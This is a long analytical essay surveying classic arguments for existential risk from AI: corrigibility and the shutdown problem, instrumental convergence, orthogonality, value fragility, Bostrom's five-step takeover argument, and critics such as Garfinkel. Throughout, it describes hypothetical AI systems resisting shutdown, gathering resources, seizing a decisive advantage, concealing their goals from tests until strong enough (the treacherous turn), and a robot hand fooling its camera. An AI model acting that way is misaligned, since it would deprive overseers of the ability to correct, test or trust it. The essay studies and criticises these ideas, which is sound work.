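One problem was that AIXI stands outside the world it reasons about, but a real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world. AIXI can't represent the possibility that a falling anvil will crush its processor, because none of the programs it considers describes AIXI itself. It also has unlimited time to think, whereas a real agent must act before it has worked out everything its beliefs imply. In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute.

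Self-improvement raised another difficulty. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. The successor will also act on proofs, so the first AI must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that in the simplest designs each AI could fully trust only a successor that reasoned in a weaker system than its own, so abilities would shrink with every generation.

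MIRI's 2015 paper "Corrigibility" also examined how to make an ideal agent accept being shut down. The chess robot shows why this is hard. Suppose its designers credit it with a bonus of 5,000 wins if they unplug it. Leaving the plug alone is then worth 8,800 expected wins, but resisting is worth 9,917, so the robot still resists. With a bonus of 12,000, it would rather be unplugged and might misbehave to make that happen. A bonus of exactly 9,000 makes being unplugged and staying on equally good, so the robot won't waste a month on resisting. But if the off switch breaks, the robot won't give up a single game to repair it, and it has no reason to put a working switch in any machine it builds.

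This work was attractive because it didn't depend on how people would build AGI. For the same reason, it gave the companies training neural networks very little they could use. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication. The shutdown problem has stayed more relevant than the rest because it requires only a system that pursues some result and can tell that a shutdown would prevent it.

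### Tools and services instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He thought a very advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The AI would calculate a plan and show it to a person, who would then decide what to do. Such a system would optimise a great deal without trying to bring anything about, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

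One weakness of this proposal is that people can check a driving route much more easily than a plan with thousands of unfamiliar steps. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a broader answer in 2016, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". Gwern argued that companies will keep removing humans from decisions, because a trading program that waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. An AI that chooses which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how to use its computing time should learn faster than one that only receives what people give it.

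OpenAI's heavy use of agents in research suggests that Gwern was largely right about the demand for them. But these agents aren't necessarily expected-utility maximisers, because a program can carry out a long series of actions without one fixed set of preferences guiding them all.

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that superhuman ability could come from many services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One might design a chip, another test the design, and a third look for safety faults. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including AI research, without any one of them pursuing a long-term goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with the view of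 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks that systems with goals will be better at complicated tasks. If he is right, developers may build such systems on purpose, or get them by accident when training for success at those tasks.

Drexler expected many specialised systems. Companies have so far instead sold one general model for a vast range of jobs, though they usually give each running copy a limited task. Carlsmith's point is a reason to think those limits may not last, since customers will pay more for a system they can trust with a larger task.

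### Do coherent preferences lead to goals?

Other objections concern the step from money pumps to dangerous goals. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique of Omohundro, accepts that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may be open to exploitation, but points out that this doesn't show an AI would be driven to start maximising it. Bostrom thought the incentive could be quite weak. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines at length the argument that sophisticated AI systems will maximise expected utility because other agents can exploit anyone who doesn't, and he concludes that it fails.

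In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Likewise, the traveller who kept moving between cities was maximising utility if they wanted a round trip. So knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility isn't enough to predict that it will seize resources or resist shutdown. That prediction also requires knowing that the AI cares about certain kinds of outcomes.

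Even a maximiser that does care about outcomes need not care about only one thing. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum post that reworks the classic argument, notes that a utility function can give weight to treating people honourably, and can value many things with diminishing returns to each. The paperclip maximiser's utility function is one of countless possible ones, and the axioms don't favour it.

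Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted Shah's logic but thought it proved less than many readers supposed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence can matter by making some outcomes more likely, even if it rules none out. She imagined an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. An outsider could invent a utility function that fits these purchases. But if the assistant is really trying to save money and get a good membership, both it and the company that made it have a reason to change how it behaves. Grace expected most changes of this kind to leave an AI pursuing its original aims with less waste, and only very rarely to leave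 it valuing exact sequences of twitches.

Grace replied that AIs could become more coherent in three ways: they could reform themselves, their makers could select for success, or more coherent AIs could displace less coherent ones. Omohundro relied mostly on self-reform, but a language model can't rewrite itself as a seed AI could. The other two ways don't require that ability. If a company rewards a model for finishing tasks, training will tend to remove habits that make it repeat steps without progress. Grace admitted that nobody knows how strong these pressures are, and that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years under them.

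In "There are no coherence theorems" (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a premise that neither Shah nor Grace had challenged. People in the early safety community often said mathematicians had proved that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must pursue a strategy that is certain to leave it worse off than another strategy would. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that preferences are complete and doesn't address certain losses.

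An agent can also have incomplete preferences without being open to a money pump. Suppose it can't rank a career in law against a career in music, and still can't when the law salary rises by $1,000. It holds the law job with the extra $1,000, swaps it for the music job, and is then offered the law job without the extra $1,000. If it accepts, it ends up with something worse than it had at first. It can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already given up. An agent that follows this rule suffers no certain loss, even though it still has no utility function that ranks the two careers.

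John Wentworth and David Lorell replied later that year that an agent with incomplete preferences might come to complete them. They compared it to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members could often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to let chance decide some disputes, and after enough of these agreements the committee would act much like a single maximiser. This gives an agent a reason to complete its preferences, but it doesn't prove that a rational agent must, and many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. Thornley has since suggested making use of incomplete preferences by training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down early and late.

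### How far instrumental convergence goes

Philosophers have recently tested Bostrom's list item by item. In 2023, J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and also to leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement or resources. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions and training methods will shape an AI's desires, so they won't be random. The useful question is therefore which means would serve the goals that real systems are likely to have. This criticism also applies to Bostrom, whose claim about "a wide range" of goals matters only if future AI systems have goals within that range.

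Peter Salib, a legal scholar, has argued against including self-improvement. An AI that can't control the goals of its improved successor faces much the same alignment problem that people face, and it may decide that improvement is too dangerous. The chess robot would have good reason to hesitate before building a better robot that might not share its goal of playing chess.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who argue that the risk is serious, accept that a desire for power might be too weak to lead to catastrophe. States seek power too, and most don't try to destroy all their rivals. But that is partly because their rivals could retaliate, and people may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI. Cappelen and his co-authors also suggest that AI systems would converge more strongly on seeking power in a hostile environment, where people constantly replaced them with newer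 models and frustrated most of their goals. In 2025, Christian Tarsney concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim predicts little unless the agent has a real chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

Instrumental convergence remains plausible as a conditional claim. An agent that cares about results in the world, has years to pursue them and could overpower anyone who interfered would often have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. The philosophical work gives much less support to the idea that intelligence alone would lead to such behaviour.

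### Two tests on language models

Whether real systems resemble the ideal agent can be partly tested. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models of many sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, drawn from 500 short descriptions. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome and measured how well the utilities predicted the choices.

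The fit improved as models became more capable. To test transitivity, the team picked sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the one in the money pump. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In more open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

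This is good evidence that large models answer such questions consistently, although nobody programmed them to, but it is weaker evidence that they have goals. The questions forced a choice, so a model with no preference still had to pick something. A model could also have learned from human writing which outcomes people generally prefer, and so answer consistently without any tendency to bring those outcomes about.

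Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes instead of preferences in "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026). They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A maximiser with the wrong goal should resemble the first model, because it would keep erring in the same direction.

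The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were generally more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less.

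A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can be higher even when its total error is lower. If a small model has 8 units of squared bias and 8 of variance, its incoherence is 0.5. A larger model with 1 unit of squared bias and 3 of variance has an incoherence of 0.75 but makes only a quarter as much error. The study also measured error against the answers the researchers wanted, so its results don't rule out a goal that would affect a model's behavior only in situations they didn't test. The models it tested date from 2025.

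The two results are compatible, because a model can rank one-sentence outcomes consistently and still act inconsistently over a long task. Long tasks matter more for the kind of danger the chess robot poses. Resisting an engineer for a month would take thousands of steps toward the same goal, and Hägele's team found that errors became less systematic as the number of steps grew. Developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce these unsystematic errors, which also make agents worse at ordinary work.

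## Intelligence without good values

Expected utility theory doesn't specify what an agent should want. Omohundro's chess robot would be just as rational if it cared only about curing malaria. So the early safety community also needed a reason to think that a superintelligence wouldn't simply work out what is right and do it. Yudkowsky believed in the 1990s that it would, but he later became the best-known defender of the opposite view.

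### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In November 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17, announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropian mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay offered reaching the singularity as fast as possible as an "Interim Meaning Of Life". By 1997 he had an argument for this goal, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* to refute it (Yudkowsky, 2008).

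He had reasoned that either some things are truly worth doing or nothing is. If nothing is, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any choice. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, they should build a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was saying either that killing everybody was right, or that nothing was right and there was no reason to hold back.

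Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has an objective meaning, in which case building the machine is worth 50 points more than not building it. If the other 90% adds nothing, building comes out 5 points ahead. But people would still rather live, even if life has no objective meaning. If killing them counts as a loss of 20 points in that case, the total becomes 5 − 18 = −13, and building is the worse choice. The older Yudkowsky also found that he had assumed, without ever stating it, that "should" would compel any mind that worked it out.

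He admitted in 2008 that his memory of these years was unreliable, but his messages from the time show how his confidence faded. At first he was sure that superintelligences would be ethical, and took this to mean that he would survive and become one. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he still expected them to be ethical, but was no longer sure they would leave anyone alive, because taking people apart for "spare atoms" might be more efficient. He suggested that it wouldn't be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, but he was also willing to accept that life might be meaningless. Either way, he thought the singularity was the only sane course, and he didn't change his plans until four years later.

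That December Yudkowsky argued about it with Bostrom, who pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. A superintelligence might recognise what is good and still not be motivated to do it, so Bostrom wanted its designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted the AI to look for correct moral answers, and thought any hand-written values would go wrong in ways their writers couldn't predict. If they defined "human" too rigidly, for example, the machine might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom (1998) thought safeguards could make this unlikely, such as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic vote.

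The later case for existential risk combined Bostrom's claim that moral knowledge need not motivate with Yudkowsky's claim that hand-written values go wrong.

Yudkowsky moved towards Bostrom's view in 2000, when he realised that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life is meaningless. One of them was Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he began to design a fallback morality, in case pure logic gave a superintelligence no motives, and expected this to be a small repair. It grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work of almost 300 pages. A Friendly AI would benefit people and not harm them. In the version he assumed, it would avoid causing involuntary pain or death and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He expected programmers to make mistakes about morality, and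 thought the most distinctive problem was to build an AI that wanted to learn what they had got wrong.

The last step came in late 2002, while Yudkowsky was working on a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he explained that human intelligence, natural selection and his imaginary effect all seemed to squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible". Such a process doesn't need a good target. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and filled space with "computers without programs to run" and energy stored for no purpose. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, as a result, he decided that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code.

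### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis is that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and final goals to two axes of a graph that meet at right angles, where a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

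Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, the thesis is hard to deny for machines that keep their goals separate from their planning. For example, a navigation program can use the same search to find the fastest route to a hospital or to a bank the driver plans to rob.

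But the thesis is only about whether such minds are possible, not how likely they are. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection against Yudkowsky on Econlib in 2016. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice. In his view, the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose.

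Early writers often tried to fill this gap by arguing that far more of the possible goals ignore human beings than favour them, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be a bad one. This is true, but developers don't pick goals at random. Almost every random string of characters fails to run as a program, yet programmers write working programs every day. Bostrom himself thought people might predict a superintelligence's goals from what its designers had managed to build in, or from the original human mind if it began as a copy of one, and he didn't conclude that its goals would be random.

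Only evidence about a particular training method can show what it produces. Suppose a company rewards an AI tutor whenever a pupil reports having understood the lesson. The tutor might learn to explain things well, or it might learn to get pupils to say they understand. Both outcomes are consistent with orthogonality, which doesn't establish how likely either one is. It only removes the hope that enough intelligence would by itself make the tutor honest.

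### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, a superintelligence should be better than people at discovering moral truths, just as it would be at discovering mathematical ones. But this would make people safe only if understanding that an act is wrong also gave the superintelligence a motive not to do it.

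Philosophers who follow David Hume deny this, because they think a belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. A fraudster, for example, may understand exactly what the victims value and use that understanding to rob them. This reply doesn't require scepticism about morality. In another message that December, Bostrom (1998) avoided taking a side on whether objective moral truths exist.

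Some realists answer that the fraudster doesn't fully understand that fraud is wrong, because anyone who did would be motivated not to commit it. Bostrom replied that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. It could then design viruses and win wars without understanding morality in the sense that would make it stop.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave another argument for this objection in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2021). They argued that the case for existential risk uses two meanings of intelligence. The machine needs general intelligence to defeat humanity, but orthogonality concerns only skill at reaching given goals. In their view, a system that can reason about anything can also reason about whether its goals are worth having.

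A highly intelligent agent could probably question its own goals, but it would need some standard to judge them by. When people give up an ambition, they usually do so because of other things they care about, such as their health or their children. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no other concern that could count against making them. This argument is good for an agent with one fixed utility function, but much weaker for a system with many vague and conflicting goals, since reflection could change those a great deal, for better or worse.

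Even if moral realism were true and a superintelligence did follow the true morality, people might not be safe. Total pleasure might be all that matters morally, for instance, and then the right act could be to replace human beings with something that feels more of it. Yudkowsky had accepted that kind of possibility in 1998.

### What a wish leaves out

If intelligence doesn't produce good values, people have to supply them. Yudkowsky argued that this is hard because human value is complex, meaning that no short description captures everything people care about. His best illustration is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine in his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". It repeatedly resets the past until a specified outcome occurs.

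Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You have no time to describe a rescue, so you ask for her to end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which fulfils your request.

The device isn't malicious. Suppose you asked for her to be more than 50 metres away within a minute. If the ordinary chance of a rescuer managing this is one in a million, and the chance of an explosion throwing her that far is one in 100,000, the pump will produce the explosion ten times out of eleven. You can add that she must be alive, but she might survive with terrible injuries. If you add that she must be unhurt, the rescuer might die instead. Each correction exposes something else you valued but hadn't thought to mention.

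The pump even has a button to press if you regret the result, and it avoids outcomes in which you press the button. In the story, a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. The condition was meant to keep you satisfied, but it is also met if you die before pressing the button.

A firefighter would need only the words "get my mother out", because firefighters already know the rest and care about it. In 2001 Yudkowsky was hopeful that an AI with this kind of understanding might not need an elaborate list of rules. People who hear about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, as in Bostrom's later example, can tell at once that it isn't friendly. Language models have since made much of that understanding easier to supply, but according to the Outcome Pump argument, the machine must also act on it.

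### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy was to have the machine work out the missing values itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested giving a superintelligence the goal of doing what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", came closer to their own ideals and had spent longer maturing as a society (quoted in the archived Wikipedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence*).

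In the proposal's simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. "Extrapolated" means the machine predicts what Fred would want if he knew the truth and had thought for longer. "Coherent" means it acts only where the extrapolated wishes of different people largely agree. If most people would want a change but a substantial minority would strongly oppose it, the machine should normally leave things as they are.

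The proposal was also meant to prevent a fight over whose values the first superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky had worried about such a fight since at least 2000. If the machine drew on everyone's wishes equally, no group would have much to gain by building it first.

It is unclear how much people would agree, though. Two people might disagree more after learning more, and the result could depend on the order in which they learned things. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. A system that extrapolates only the wishes of living humans will protect animals only if those humans would want it to. The largest problem is that the proposal describes a goal without explaining how to give it to a machine. If developers can't reliably give an AI the goal of fetching a diamond, they can't reliably give it this one. Yudkowsky later came to think the first powerful AI should have a limited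 task, and that people should try something as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition only once they were very confident in their methods.

### The two paperclip maximisers

The best-known example of intelligence without good values is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible. In the version Bostrom published in 2003, its makers give it this goal, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms it can use. Its makers' mistake was to give it a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

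In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, developers try to make an AI with sensible goals, but the process leaves it with a goal that they didn't choose and don't know about. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be to make enormous numbers of tiny molecular shapes, which might look like paperclips. Natural selection had a similar result in humans. It favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

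A more careful instruction might prevent the first disaster. It would do nothing about the second, because the instruction never became the machine's goal.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal, so that nobody would have to write the goal down. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hibbard's reply that a machine better than any human at recognising expressions would "certainly not be fooled" by the smiley faces.

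Hibbard was right that an accurate recogniser would reject the molecular faces. But if every smile in the training examples belongs to a happy person, the examples fit both "happy person" and "smile-shaped pattern", and training can't reveal which one the machine has learned. The difference appears only when the machine meets a case that fits one but not the other. A powerful machine that had learned the second would create such cases itself, because molecular smiles take far fewer resources to make than happy people.

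In an online debate in January 2026, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropian list, each said that he may have come up with the paperclip example, which Bostrom then made popular, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both using the example by 2003. In the same debate, Yudkowsky called Friendly AI a failed project because developers can't inspect the inner workings of current models. That worry belongs to the second, less widely known version of the example.

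Neither story shows that such a machine is likely. Bostrom's version requires developers who can install a goal very precisely but choose a terrible one. Yudkowsky's requires a training process that produces a goal with no natural limit, and a system in which nothing else is strong enough to restrain that goal.

### Does one missing value ruin the future?

Both stories also assume that a future with the wrong goal would be almost worthless. Yudkowsky defended this in "Value Is Fragile" (2009), arguing that only a future shaped by detailed human values would avoid this outcome. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. In 2013 he compared getting most values right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your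 friend.

Whether this is right depends on how values combine. Suppose people value ten things equally, and a superintelligence divides 100 units of resources among nine of them and gives the tenth nothing.

| How the total value depends on the ten amounts | Best possible total | Total with one left out | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Add their square roots, so each has diminishing returns | 31.6 | 30 | 95% |
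| Multiply them and take the tenth root | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Only the last row behaves like a telephone number. Some human values seem to work that way. If nobody is conscious, it hardly matters how much art or comfort there is, because nobody experiences it. Other values look more like the second row. A future without music would be poorer, but most people wouldn't call it worthless. Yudkowsky said that losing any one of several values would destroy nearly all value, but he didn't say this of every value.

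Leaving a value out is also very different from giving it too little weight. If the machine in the last row gives the neglected value one unit and the other nine 11 units each, the total is about 8.7, or 87% of the best possible. Value is fragile in this example only when something essential gets nothing. A machine that gave at least a little weight to everything people care about might therefore produce a fairly good future, provided it didn't treat its goals as interchangeable and put all its resources into the easiest one.

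Yudkowsky expected some readers to reply that any intelligent machine would develop boredom for practical reasons, because a system that never tries anything new learns nothing. He thought this would differ from human boredom, which makes people tire even of their favourite song. A gambler choosing among slot machines, for example, should try each for a while, but once sure which pays best, should play that one forever.

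In "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out mathematically when an incomplete goal becomes disastrous. In their model, a machine takes resources away from whatever its goal omits, and under certain conditions this can make people's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The result improves if people can keep updating the goal as they notice what is missing, much as Bostrom suggested with his democratic clause in 1998. But the machine has to allow these updates, and a maximiser usually has a reason to protect its current goal.

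## The combined argument of 2014 and its later versions

A machine that improves quickly might have good goals, and a machine with bad goals might be too weak to act on them. The ideas in the early case for existential risk predict a catastrophe only in combination. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, combined them in 2014 and explained why people might not notice the danger in time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay, reconstructs the argument as numbered premises, because the book often leaves its exact conclusion unstated. It can be put in five steps:

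1. A sudden jump. An AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before its rivals can catch up.
2. A decisive strategic advantage. The first superintelligence has a large enough lead to take control of the world.
3. An arbitrary goal. Unless its makers manage something difficult, its final goal has little to do with human welfare.
4. Convergent means. Almost any such goal gives it a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove anyone who might interfere.
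5. Concealment. It behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so people discover its real goal when resistance is useless.

The argument needs both its third and fourth premises. Even if nearly every goal would lead a machine to take people's resources, it still matters which goal the machine has, because the goals people would want to give it are exceptions. A machine whose goals included people having enough to eat would have no reason to seize their farmland, because they already use it to grow food.

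Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe was a "plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, and he admitted that the reasoning still had loose ends.

### How one machine could win

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination. An actor with this lead could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a dominant AI, a tyranny, a democracy or a set of self-enforcing global rules.

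Leads in technology are usually short. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century races over weapons and spaceflight, including the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the nearest follower was between one month and five years behind. If a machine becomes superintelligent in days or weeks, even a lead of a few months is enough for the leading project to finish before the next one starts. If the process takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

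At intermediate speeds of growth, a modest lead can still be decisive. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, where the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival reaches human-level AI six months later and moves at the same speed. The leader has a superintelligence in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. The leader could use those three months to disable the rival. A decisive advantage therefore requires growth fast enough to turn months of lead into a large difference in power, but it doesn't require an explosion that takes only hours.

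Having a superintelligence three months early would also have to be enough to defeat everyone else, including states with armies and nuclear weapons. So far, no AI company has had anything like this lead.

### Concealment until it is too late

Bostrom argued that good behaviour in a closed test environment would not show that an AI was safe to release. An unsafe AI would also have a reason to behave well there, since it would know that bad behaviour would keep it locked up. He called its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. The idea had appeared earlier in science fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), an intelligent computer program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

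Suppose an AI's makers think there is a 60% chance that it is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe and will misbehave in tests, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe and will deliberately pass them. If it passes, they can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 60/70, or about 86%. Further passes won't raise that figure, because a safe AI and a concealing one would both pass every time. The makers might be able to tell them apart by inspecting the AI's internal workings, but Bostrom thought a clever enough AI could disguise those too.

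The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of deliberate concealment. If the makers had put it at 0.1%, a pass would leave them 99.8% confident that the system was safe. The treacherous turn explains why good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think concealment is likely.

A treacherous turn doesn't always involve a long deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal hasn't changed, and it had nothing to hide until it thought of the electrodes.

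### What depends on each premise

| If this premise is false | This no longer follows |
|---|---|
| A sudden jump | One system outruns all the others, and people meet dangerous AI with no experience of weaker versions |
| A decisive strategic advantage | The goals of a single system decide everyone's future |
| An arbitrary goal | The system's control of the world would be bad for people |
| Convergent means | A system with a strange goal would harm anyone (it might count grains of sand and ignore people) |
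| Concealment | Tests before release would miss the danger |

If the argument is right, the most important thing AI developers lose is the ability to work by trial and error. SpaceX's first three rockets failed to reach orbit, and its engineers used what they learned to make the fourth succeed in 2008. Even a team that learns nothing from its failures has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if each attempt has a 25% chance of success. If the team can't try again after a failure, its chance is only 25%. Bostrom pointed out that there can be at most one failure that causes an existential catastrophe.

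People lose the chance to learn in this way only if several premises hold together. A sudden jump in capability leaves no slightly weaker systems to practise on. A decisive strategic advantage makes the first serious failure irreversible, and concealment hides the smaller failures that would have been warnings. If AI improves gradually and some misaligned systems are bad at hiding their misalignment, people get many attempts.

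### Arguments without the jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019), then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined how much of the book's argument depended on the sudden jump. He concluded that the jump was crucial to the claims about a decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn and the failure of trial and error, and so to the claim that catastrophe was likely. By 2019, though, several prominent arguments for working on AI risk no longer included it.

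Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the sudden jump in capability from the argument but kept misalignment as the source of the danger. In their view, if people use misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. A machine trying to seize the world by itself must be far ahead of the next-best machine, but for AI systems in general to gain control, they only have to be far ahead of people, however evenly matched they are with each other.

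Other arguments were not about alignment. Adamczewski discussed the misuse of AI, a greater chance of war between major powers, and competition that erodes what people value. He thought these risks were rarely existential in scale. The list has since grown. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with an argument much like Bostrom's, about highly competent agents with the wrong goals, but it doesn't mention a jump. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment, and calls for preparing for many other developments.

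Adamczewski asked people who worked on AI risk which argument actually motivated them. One reader replied that many of those who relied on the jump had always given it less than a 50% chance, perhaps much less, but thought that was enough to justify preparing for it. This is a reasonable position, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. If the chance of a jump is 10%, an argument that depends on one can support at most a 10% chance of catastrophe.

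### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, became interested in AI risk by reading Bostrom's book, which he found convincing. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview in which he explains why he changed his mind.

Garfinkel's first objection was to the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI changes the world very little until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine that can do roughly what a human brain can. Many discussions ask how quickly that machine would then become superintelligent, but Garfinkel doubted that it would arrive so suddenly. He thought AI would more likely take over one task after another, so the first system able to do everything a person can would appear in a world already full of powerful AI. He put the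 chance of a really large jump below 10%. He has been right so far, since AI systems were doing valuable work across the economy long before any of them could do every human job.

Garfinkel also doubted that giving machines good goals would be as hard as the classic arguments suggested. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face, but developers can train a system to do it, so they might also be able to train one to follow human preferences. He thought it was a mistake to predict an AI's goals by counting the possible ones, since developers don't pick goals at random.

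He also had a reply to the treacherous turn. He argued that if progress is gradual, clumsy attempts at deception should appear before skilled ones. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it looked as if it was holding the object, which people noticed. Even if deceptive systems went undetected 90% of the time, he expected that some would be caught once there were very many of them.

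If 100 systems each try once, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that nobody catches any of them is about 1 in 38,000. But companies now run huge numbers of copies of the same few models. Identical copies are likely to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them may give people far fewer than a hundred separate chances to catch one.

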